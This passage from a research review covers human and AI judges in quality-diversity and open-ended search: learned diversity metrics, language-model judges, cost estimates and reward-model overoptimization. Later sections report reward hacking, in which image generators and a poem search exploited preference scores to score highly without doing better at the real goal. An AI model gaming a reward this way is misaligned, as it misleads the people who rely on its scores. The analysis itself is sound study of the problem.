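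DivHF also uses a different loss, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to similarities instead of scores. The probability $P$ of the rater's answer depends on the gap between the model's similarity for the pair the rater called most similar and its similarity for the pair the rater called most different. The penalty $-\ln P$ shrinks as the gap widens but, unlike the triplet loss, never reaches zero, so even answers that the model already predicts correctly keep influencing the training.

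Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots. The true metric was the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, and a formula again stood in for the raters, this time giving 25,000 answers. They compared DivHF with the same network trained on QDHF's loss and with an autoencoder that received no feedback. The first three columns of figures show how often each model ranked the three pairs correctly, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The last three show the QD score as a share of the score achieved with the true metric.

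| Robot | Autoencoder, correct | QDHF's loss, correct | DivHF, correct | Autoencoder, score | QDHF's loss, score | DivHF, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 40% | 29% | 48% |

Feedback clearly helped the models learn what counted as different. The autoencoder did no better than guessing on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. DivHF predicted the answers better than QDHF's loss on three robots and about as well on the fourth. Its advantage in the search was small, though, and it did slightly worse on Walker2D.

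Both methods performed far worse than the true metric, even with 25 times as many answers as QDHF had received for the arm. Wang and colleagues' network had to infer foot contact from recordings of whole movements, without convenient features, so this may be a more realistic estimate of how hard learning a metric is. Their results also weaken Ding and colleagues' suggestion that prediction accuracy shows whether the feedback is sufficient. On HalfCheetah, a simplified version of DivHF ranked only 35% of the sets correctly, yet its QD score was 60% higher than the full version's.

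Wang and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation and leave to future work the case where people disagree about what counts as different. Neither team used human answers to test its method on robots. The only human similarity judgments behind these results are those used to train DreamSim.

### Learning which cells a person would pick

A system can also learn from a person's choices without changing the diversity metric. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2022) does this in a program that designs spaceships for the video game Space Engineers. An emitter is the part of a quality diversity algorithm that picks which cell to breed from. The player picks a cell, and a model trained on the player's past picks chooses further cells for several automatic steps. The player therefore sees more new ships for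 each decision.

The program picks a cell using the probability formula that Rajagopalan and colleagues use for a choice among images, but first divides each estimate of the player's liking by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the chances more even. With two cells rated 1 and 0, the favorite has an 88% chance at a temperature of 0.5 and a 62% chance at a temperature of 2.

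Each of 52 players tried four versions for six rounds each and ranked the resulting ships. One version had no automatic steps, one took them at random, one kept repeating the player's latest choice, and one used the learned model. The rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.764). Players rated the variety of ships at 2.40 out of 4 with the learned model and 2.42 with random steps. One player complained of "a couple of variations of a fairly similar shape".

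Gallotta and colleagues conclude that the generator's ships were too similar and that six rounds were too many. The metric may also have contributed, because the grid's axes were two ratios between the ship's dimensions, which don't capture many things a player might notice. Choosing cells better can't recover differences that the grid doesn't measure. The study did not vary the axes, so this is a guess.

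### Newer metrics without human answers

Recent work has not settled whether people are needed to define difference, at least for robots. AutoQD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, looks at how often a robot finds itself in each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting less. It converts each combination $X$ into a list of numbers $\phi(X)$, and measures how far apart two robots are by comparing their averages:

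$$\text{distance}(P,Q) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[\phi(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\phi(Y)] \big\rVert$$

$P$ and $Q$ describe how often each robot meets each combination. With a suitable $\phi$, the distance is zero only if the two robots behave identically. AutoQD compresses these averages into a few numbers, giving more weight to robots that perform well, and updates the compression as the archive grows.

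Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used grids designed by experts to compare AutoQD, which learns its diversity metric without people, with a search that used the expert metrics directly. AutoQD scored higher on all six tasks, by factors from 1.2 to 3.4. As in the mazes of Pugh and colleagues, searching directly for the variety people wanted was not the best way to find it.

AutoQD needs a complete record of situations and actions, which is available for a simulated robot but not for a picture or a melody. It can also favor differences that few viewers would care about. On HalfCheetah, it found many slow ways of sliding forward through subtle joint movements. On Walker2D, it focused on the feet and missed walks that lift the whole leg. A rater comparing these robots might have judged many of them alike, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis did not compare AutoQD with QDHF.

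Other systems let an AI model judge novelty. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbors in the archive and decides whether it is new enough to keep. The archive kept growing throughout the search, but the average distance between its entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the model kept admitting entries that differed from their neighbors but lay within the range the archive already covered.

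QDHF partly avoids this problem because its grid has a fixed number of cells. But it also learns from comparisons among artifacts the search has already found, and the last comparison takes place halfway through the search. If the search later finds a new kind of artifact, the projection places it by the features that mattered among the old ones. It may then land in a cell that an older artifact already holds, and the program will delete it unless it scores higher.

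## AI models standing in for human judges

Preference models and learned diversity metrics depend on people's answers to a particular question about one kind of artifact. When a search produces something outside that range, someone has to collect new answers. General AI models learn instead from huge collections of photographs or text that people produced for other reasons, and they can often label a picture or rate a story without further training. Researchers have therefore used them in place of human judges during the search.

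### A classifier as the judge of novelty

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the innovation engine, which replaces the hand-written distance in novelty search with an image classifier. They wanted a search that would treat a church and a mosque as different kinds of picture, but not two screens of random static. The version they built is a form of MAP-Elites:

1. A CPPN, the kind of network that draws Picbreeder's pictures, produces an image.
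2. A classifier trained on labeled photographs gives the image a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of 1,000 categories.
3. The archive has one cell per category. The image enters every cell where its confidence beats the occupant's.
4. The program mutates an image from the archive and returns to step 2.

The classifier's categories serve as the diversity metric, and its confidence serves as the performance measure. But high confidence doesn't mean a person would agree with the label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already used this kind of search to make images that people could not recognize but that a classifier labeled with high confidence, at least 99.6% for one example in the magazine Nautilus. This is probably because the classifier only had to learn what separates one category from the other 999, and a characteristic texture may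 be enough for that.

The list of categories is also fixed. A picture of something new has no cell of its own, so the search keeps it only if it resembles something on the list.

### A language model that scores quality and difference

A language model doesn't need a fixed list, because a researcher can ask it about any quality in plain words. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used this to search for stories, opinion pieces and poems. Their method, QDAIF, also builds on MAP-Elites:

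1. The program starts an archive from three hand-picked examples.
2. It puts some archived texts into a prompt, and a language model writes another text of the same kind.
3. A second language model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the text is good and on topic. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" gives the quality score.
4. The same model says, for example, whether a story is closer to romance or horror. The relative probability of the two answers determines the story's cell.
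5. The new text competes for its cell under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

In QDAIF's poetry experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged all the poems. It assigned each poem to one of five genres and one of five tones, which gives 25 cells, and rated it from 1 to 10, so the maximum QD score was 250. QDAIF reached 130 after 200 steps, compared with 76 for requesting 200 poems without guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting a single starting poem.

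QDAIF compares less favorably with a request that names the categories. It left some cells empty, including limericks, until the researchers had it ask for a randomly chosen genre and tone at each step. This version scored about the same as asking GPT-4 for a good poem of a random genre and tone, with no evolution. Evolution therefore added little to the score once the researchers knew which kinds of poem they wanted, although rewriting did let a poem carry over imagery from its parent.

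QDAIF's advantage was also smaller when people judged the texts than when the language model did. For stories and opinions, its QD score was significantly higher than every alternative's when the model scored the texts. When people rated a sample without knowing which method produced each text, QDAIF scored 0.772 and a fixed prompt with no search scored 0.767. They gave the fixed prompt's texts a higher average quality rating (4.13 against 3.90). The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues, so the test was small and not very independent.

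The model was better at sorting texts into categories than at ranking the best ones. People agreed with it about the category of QDAIF's texts 83% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. But its quality scores matched theirs less closely when it scored a text between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the score without improving the text. Scores above 0.995 matter most late in a search, when most cells already hold a high-scoring text.

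QDAIF also inherits the problem of choosing what to measure. When the researchers asked for stories that varied by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact, which no one had told the program to consider.

### A language model that picks the next task

Some open-ended searches produce tasks for a learning agent. Tasks that are new and learnable are easy to find, but most are pointless, like setting out the same silverware in slightly different arrangements. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, look for tasks that are interesting as well. They argue that language models have absorbed a sense of this because people constantly write about what interests and bores them. OMNI works as follows:

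1. The program regularly tests the agent and compares its recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. A large gap means that the agent is improving or forgetting, so the task gets a high weight.
2. A language model receives a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and a list of other tasks. It says which of these people would find interesting to learn next.
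3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It draws tasks at random in proportion to their weights, trains the agent on them, and returns to step 1.

If $w_i$ is the weight from step 1 and $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, the probability of training on task $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Suppose there are only two tasks, and learning progress gives "collect seven wood" a weight of 0.6 and "make stone pickaxe" a weight of 0.4. On those weights alone, the wood task would get 60% of the training. If the model labels it boring, its share falls to about 0.15%.

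The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. Each boring task repeated an interesting one with a larger number. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world, and in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 proposed the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

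| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent learned a larger number of the boring tasks when the program mostly ignored them, presumably because an agent that can make a stone pickaxe has also learned to collect plenty of wood. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as an ideal judge that always sorted tasks into interesting and boring as the researchers had.

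That division makes the test easier than its name suggests. The boring tasks were repetitions, and in two further experiments they were combinations of other tasks or rewordings of the same task. Recognizing these requires a good grasp of language, but not the ability to judge which unfamiliar task might lead to something worthwhile.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks and let language models write new simulated worlds in code:

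1. The program picks a random task from an archive that starts with three descriptions, and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agent failed to learn.
2. A language model proposes a new task that is interesting and within the agent's reach.
3. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
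4. A second judgment of interest compares the task with its nearest neighbors in the archive. The program discards the task if it adds nothing new.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that learned a similar one.
6. If the agent succeeds, the task enters the archive. If it fails, the language model revises the world, and after several failures the program archives the task as failed.

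In the run that Faldor and colleagues present in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judgment rejected one. The failures were useful, for example when an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform and later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no judgments of interest. In three long runs of each version, with no agent training, the full system produced a wider variety of tasks. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts only the new tasks an agent solved that a language model calls interesting. This second result is partly circular, because a similar judgment had guided the search. In a user study, fifty people agreed with the system 72.7% of the time on whether agents had completed their tasks, but nobody checked whether people found the tasks interesting.

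### Picbreeder with AI users

Picbreeder is a better test of taste because it has a record of what people chose. Earle and colleagues reran it with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the users.

At the start of a session, the model sees 100 pictures from the archive, 20 each from the top-rated, the best recent, the most branched, the newest, and a random selection. It branches from one or starts afresh, picks parents from 15 pictures in each of 20 generations, then publishes one picture with a title. A fresh copy of the model regularly rates pictures from 1 to 5. Sessions have a fixed length because models that could publish at any time repeatedly did so almost immediately.

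Earle and colleagues varied how many earlier steps the model could see, how often a random choice replaced its own, and how many personas it played. The personas were short descriptions, such as a plumber looking for leaks in the picture. By default the model saw one earlier step, with no random choices and no persona. Each setting had six runs with different random seeds, and each run had 2,000 sessions.

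Two of their measures are covering radii. The program converts each picture to a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together. It then selects 100 pictures one at a time, always taking the one farthest from those already selected. If $C$ is this set and $d$ is distance, the radius is

$$r = \max_{x}\ \min_{c \in C} d(x, c)$$

Coverage is the distance from the most isolated remaining picture to its nearest representative. Visual coverage measures this distance between the pictures themselves, and semantic coverage measures it between captions that an AI model wrote for them. Tree balance is low when most pictures descend from a few favorites.

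| Who chose | Match to named objects | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
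| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

On visual coverage, the default model beat chance by 0.002, which is no larger than the uncertainty in either score. That closed about 3% of the gap between chance and people, compared with about 10% on semantic coverage. With no memory, or with ten steps of memory, the model did clearly worse than chance on both measures.

The default model scores well above chance and near people only on the match to named objects. However, it had instructions to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", while people on Picbreeder had no such assignment. The score therefore shows that the model could steer toward recognizable things when given that goal, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence about undirected discovery.

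Tree balance was low because the model kept returning to the same pictures. Replacing some of its choices with random ones produced more varied pictures, but they still came from a few ancestors. Even when every choice within a session was random, the model kept branching from the same pictures. Earle and colleagues think this tendency could be a barrier to using such models for open-ended search.

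The result was often an archive full of near-duplicates. Default runs contained dozens of minor variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. With ten steps of memory, several runs filled with soda cans seen from above. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, lists the top-rated pictures from one such run, and all of them are can lids with a perfect score of 5. Copies of the model that had not seen the sessions gave the ratings, so a second opinion from the same model did not correct the fixation.

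Personas were the most effective remedy, but only in large numbers. With ten personas, each tended to stay within its own small part of the archive. For example, one that was searching for the red of terracotta published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a persona rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 pictures on display, so it usually had to build on another persona's.

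The runs with 1,000 personas have the best coverage of any model setting, and their semantic coverage exceeds the human score. But 10–20% of their pictures were dense, noisy patterns that a person can't make sense of, and these hardly appeared in the other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns work like the fooling images that classifiers mislabel, perhaps because a model playing a role can read almost anything into them. Noise also raises the score, because the covering radius gives a better score to pictures that lie far from the others, whether or not they mean anything, and a captioning model may describe each meaningless pattern differently. The human-level score is therefore weak evidence of human-level variety.

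Two lineages that both end in a car show a difference that the numbers may not capture. In the human archive, the car's published ancestors include a face, an eye and a frog. The model's lineage runs from an abstract chrome bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so nearly every step is related to cars. This is only one pair of examples, but it fits Earle and colleagues' impression that people take larger leaps.

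The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes, while two smaller Qwen models produced only noise. Earle and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so they did not test moderate randomness combined with many personas, which might do better than either alone.

### How well models match expert taste

A model can agree with an expert overall and still miss what the expert values most. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack asked an artist to rank 100 abstract line drawings made with the artist's own software, which took 1,500 comparisons. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then compared every pair. The correlation between the artist's ranking and the model's was 0.80, where 1 means identical order. Older formulas based on visual complexity reached at most 0.43.

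The two top-five lists shared no drawings, though. The top tens shared about one, and the top twenties about nine. Many of the 100 drawings were messy results of random settings, so much of the overall agreement probably came from telling these apart from orderly ones. A search breeds mainly from the top of the ranking, where the agreement was weakest.

The artist used the model to evolve new drawings, and some seemed artistically useful. But over several generations the drawings tended to become too dark and dense, even when the prompt included an instruction to avoid this. The artist still preferred the model to a faster scoring method with a similar correlation (0.79), because changing the prompt visibly changed the results.

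Research proposals are a harder case because their value is uncertain even to specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

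The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the range of chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark gives little evidence of which weaker models are better. Several of the low-scoring models were among the best at general tasks, so strength in other areas doesn't guarantee good judgment here. Baig and colleagues think future models could still close the gap, because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

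Baig and colleagues found two faults in the models' judgments. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

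Experts are an unreliable standard too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues had to select the clearest cases, so it leaves out most of the proposals whose value was in dispute. An early-stage project, *TastyBench*, avoided opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Frontier models did badly at this too, although the project's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

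In searches like the one for poems, the same model produces the candidates and decides which ones survive. If the model favors its own way of writing, the search will reinforce that style, and the problem won't show up in the model's scores.

### Cost, consistency and familiar taste

The first practical reason to use AI judges is speed. Krol and McCormack's model compared 4,950 pairs of drawings in 16 minutes, or about five per second, on a single graphics card. OMNI had to sort through more than a thousand tasks repeatedly as the agent improved, which would be tedious for a person.

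Large models can be expensive. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run with full memory and as many pictures as the human archive costs about $10,000. That is roughly five cents for each choice within a session, while Picbreeder's visitors worked for free.

Models are also more consistent than people in some respects. When GPT-4 rated the same poem several times, its scores differed by no more than one point. But consistency helps a search only if the judgments are sound, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bradley and colleagues suggest combining several different models in the hope that their mistakes differ. Earle and colleagues similarly assigned sessions at random to several Gemini models, but the mixture matched named objects less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

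These models are useful because of their broad knowledge, but they learn what is interesting from what people have already written and drawn. The main objection to them is that they may therefore favor artifacts that resemble past successes. They would have little reason to keep a stepping stone, which often doesn't look valuable when it first appears. The can lids and the chrome birds are consistent with this, though the instruction to aim for familiar objects probably contributed.

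Faldor and colleagues reply that a judge that sees a growing archive of discoveries could make sound judgments well beyond its training data, because each new artifact changes what it compares against. They add that a search would still be useful even if it only recreated environments people had already thought of. They searched online for the environments their system had made and found no matches, but left the larger claim to future research.

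The experiments suggest that this reply holds for one part of the job, detecting repetition. OMNI's model could tell almost perfectly whether an artifact repeated something in the archive by comparing it with the relevant list. But on TASTE, most models did no better than guessing when predicting which of two unfamiliar artifacts would prove more fruitful. A search could use a model to filter out repetition and let people choose among the remaining artifacts. It could also leave that choice partly to chance, which helped somewhat in the Picbreeder experiment.

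Zhang and colleagues propose that people periodically evaluate the model's judgments and that developers retrain the model on those evaluations. They expect any fixed judge to become unreliable once a search optimizes against it. They did not test the proposal.

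## How many human judgments a growing search needs

Zhang and colleagues propose that people keep checking a search, but the checks have to fit into the time people can give. A Picbreeder user who breeds for 20 generations makes 20 selections and sees 300 images to publish one picture. If a search tries a million candidates, rating each one once at five seconds apiece would take about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work for one person. Having five people rate each candidate would take about 7,000 hours in total.

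Similarity judgments can take even more work per artifact. In the image runs of Ding and colleagues, QDHF generated 2,000 images and used 10,000 judgments, or five per image. (The settings they list, 200 iterations of five images, would produce only 1,000 images.) A person would need about 14 hours to make the judgments for one run. Ding and colleagues ran the method on 200 prompts and used DreamSim for all the judgments. The roughly 140,000 human votes in DreamSim's training set would take about 195 hours at the same speed, so using the model saved human time overall after about 14 prompts.

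The easier robot tests used far fewer answers per candidate. In the arm test, 1,000 simulated answers guided a search through 100,000 candidates, and in the maze test, 200 guided a search through 200,000.

Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can be "intractably expensive", and ask what kinds of human input give the most leverage.

### Paying a crowd

The most direct way to get more judgments is to buy them. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to breed CPPN images like those on Picbreeder. In each task, a worker rated each of the nine images in a population from 1 to 5 for aesthetic appeal and earned $0.05. Five workers rated each generation, and a run lasted ten generations, so it used 50 tasks and cost $2.50. Across all the experiments,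 726 workers completed 2,300 tasks for a total of $115.

An image's share of the offspring depended on how many of the five workers had given it their highest rating. Averaging the ratings had worked less well in preliminary trials because many interesting images got high ratings from some workers and low ratings from others, so they ranked below images that most workers found acceptable.

Human ratings led to higher-scoring images when an algorithm had selected the starting images. Some runs started from random CPPNs, and others from images an algorithm had selected for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. New workers then rated the favorites from the first and last generations. The final images from the preselected start scored significantly higher than both their own starting images and the final images from the random start.

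In another experiment, paid workers rated arrangements of the same four pictures. The task was not very enjoyable, but the layouts still improved over ten generations. Payment can therefore extend interactive evolution to tasks that would not attract volunteers.

A paid crowd lacks continuity, though. Of the 620 workers in the image experiments, 419 completed only one task, so they never saw what their choices led to. A worker could reward an alien that happened to look like a car, but could not keep evolving it over several generations as Stanley did.

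At Lehman and Miikkulainen's prices, having five workers rate each of a million images would cost about $28,000. A worker who spends five seconds per image would earn only $4 an hour. At $15 an hour, the total would be about $104,000. Lehman and Miikkulainen also point out that human labor, unlike computing, does not keep getting cheaper.

Some games collect judgments during play instead of paying for them. In Galactic Arms Race, weapons evolve based on implicit feedback from players. The lecture slides *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview* report 379,081 weapons from over 1,000 players in two months. This approach requires artifacts that people want to use.

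### Letting novelty search run between choices

A program can also do more of the searching between one human choice and the next. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested this on the deceptive mazes. The screen showed 12 robots as trails through the maze. The user selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons:

- **Step** bred the next generation directly from the selected robots.
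- **Novelty** bred a pool of 250 from them and ran novelty search in the background until it had found at least 12 robots that behaved differently from everything seen in the session. The most novel appeared first.
- **Optimize** ran a goal-driven search from the selected robots until one succeeded or the user stopped it.

Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved every maze five times. Five people each did six runs per maze without the Novelty button. Woolley and Stanley also ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

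| Method | Medium maze, robots tested | Medium maze, human choices | Hard maze, robots tested | Hard maze, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 30 | 7,481 | 32 |
| Person without novelty search | 12,741 | 149 | 24,447 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 0 | 33,320 | 0 |
| Automatic search with waypoints | 22,594 | 0 | 26,954 | 0 |

In the hard maze, a person working with novelty search made one choice for about every 234 robots, compared with one selection for every 15 images on Picbreeder. A run took less than seven minutes on average, including computing time. At that rate, a million candidates would take about 4,300 choices and 15 hours.

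Users could see the way through the maze, but the waypoints gave the automatic search the same information, and it still tested more than three times as many robots. People without the Novelty button could also see the maze, yet they needed 37 times as many choices on the hard maze, although a few very long runs probably inflate that average.

The 15-hour estimate is still optimistic for other searches, because a trail through a maze takes only a moment to judge and everyone knew where the robots were supposed to end up. The method also relies on the novelty measure for most decisions. Users never saw most of the 7,481 robots, so a promising difference that the measure did not capture could easily have gone unnoticed.

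### Choosing which cases to ask about

A program that trains a preference model can select the comparisons from which the model will learn most. If the model gives image A a 95% chance of beating image B, a person's answer provides about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the model gives even odds. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a simple rule that picks pairs according to the model's uncertainty.

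When a model gives two images even odds, it may not know which one people prefer, or it may have learned that people are evenly split. Collecting more answers reduces the model's ignorance but can't resolve a real disagreement. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) use a network that estimates its own uncertainty about the reward, and they update it as answers arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a language model trained in the usual way on 200,000. They expect a million labels to match a billion used in the usual way, but this is an extrapolation.

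Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got comparable or better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with as little as one-sixth of the data. Two of their rules for choosing pairs favor those with a large predicted gap in quality, because such pairs are useful for fine-tuning a language model. This is nearly the opposite of asking about close calls, so the best question depends on how developers will use the answer. Annotators also differ in reliability, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes methods that therefore select the annotator along with the comparison.

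These results come from training language models. In an open-ended search, an answer also matters more if it affects many later artifacts, for example because the program often breeds from the artifact that was judged. This is only a rough guide, because stepping stones are hard to spot in advance.

### Reusing a preference model

Training a preference model once and applying it to every later candidate saves the most human judgments. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained on about 5 million human votes comparing images from more than 100 generators. At five seconds per vote, hired raters would need about 7,000 hours to cast that many, but the trained model can then score any number of images.

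Even with this much data, its developers add a separate penalty for reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as exploiting weaknesses in a reward to score highly while doing badly at the real goal. Several projects have documented it in image generators trained on preference scores:

- In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from the second version of HPS kept rising while image quality collapsed at around training step 160, with severe oversaturation.
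- In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a second preference score that played no part in training rose at first, then stalled or fell. The generator began adding people that nobody had requested, and drifted toward anime.
- In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 received a prompt for a conical chef hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person and still got a high score.

### How far a search can push

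Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" preference model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the pairs, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They optimized with reinforcement learning (RL) and with best-of-n, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

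They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at $\alpha/\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

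| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six, although the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

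Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why a proxy's score can rise more than the true score. If the proxy's score is the true score plus random error, selecting high scores partly selects answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. Under simple assumptions, this makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but more optimization still helps. They attribute the eventual fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers.

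More data reduced the problem, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Extra passes over the same comparisons did not help.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. For $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they found that it grows roughly as

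$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

They also used a gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. In the main test, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\ln M$ did almost as well (99.0%), so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

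The formula also suggests that once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, further optimization has no expected benefit and may make results worse. For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so the number of candidates worth choosing from grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The derivation assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, which is too pessimistic for models that generalize. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

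### Leaving the region that raters labeled

The usual protection against over-optimization is to limit how far a system may move from its starting point. Such a limit would defeat the purpose of an open-ended search. Because novelty search favors artifacts unlike any already found, including those raters have labeled, it moves toward artifacts on which a preference model is likely to be least reliable.

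Quality diversity reduces the pressure in one way, because candidates compete only within their own cell of a grid. Keeping the best of a million independent candidates corresponds to a KL of about 12.8. Spreading them evenly over 2,500 cells and keeping the best of the 400 in each lowers that to about 5 per cell. But evolution builds on earlier winners, so the pressure accumulates over generations. The grid also reserves cells for unusual artifacts, whose high scores may be mistakes, and the program keeps breeding from whatever scored highest.

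Fresh labels can correct the model as the search moves. Gao and colleagues estimate their value for a system that covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy trained on new labels at each stage. Under RL, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

The benefit grows with $d$, so fresh labels help more when a search travels far. Each doubling of the number of stages adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from stage to stage.

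If each stage needs 2,000 comparisons, the number below which the proxies learned almost nothing, raters would spend about 2.8 hours per stage and about 140 hours over 50 stages. That is a tenth of the time needed to rate a million candidates once. A new kind of artifact may need many more comparisons, while updating an existing model may need fewer. The total rating time would therefore depend mostly on how often the search reaches unfamiliar kinds of artifacts, and raters would be needed for as long as the search ran.

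Raters also have to spend time on the newest artifacts. If 5% of an archive is new and the program samples it evenly, only about 200 of the 4,000 artifacts shown in 2,000 comparisons will be new.

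## Whether human choice narrows the search

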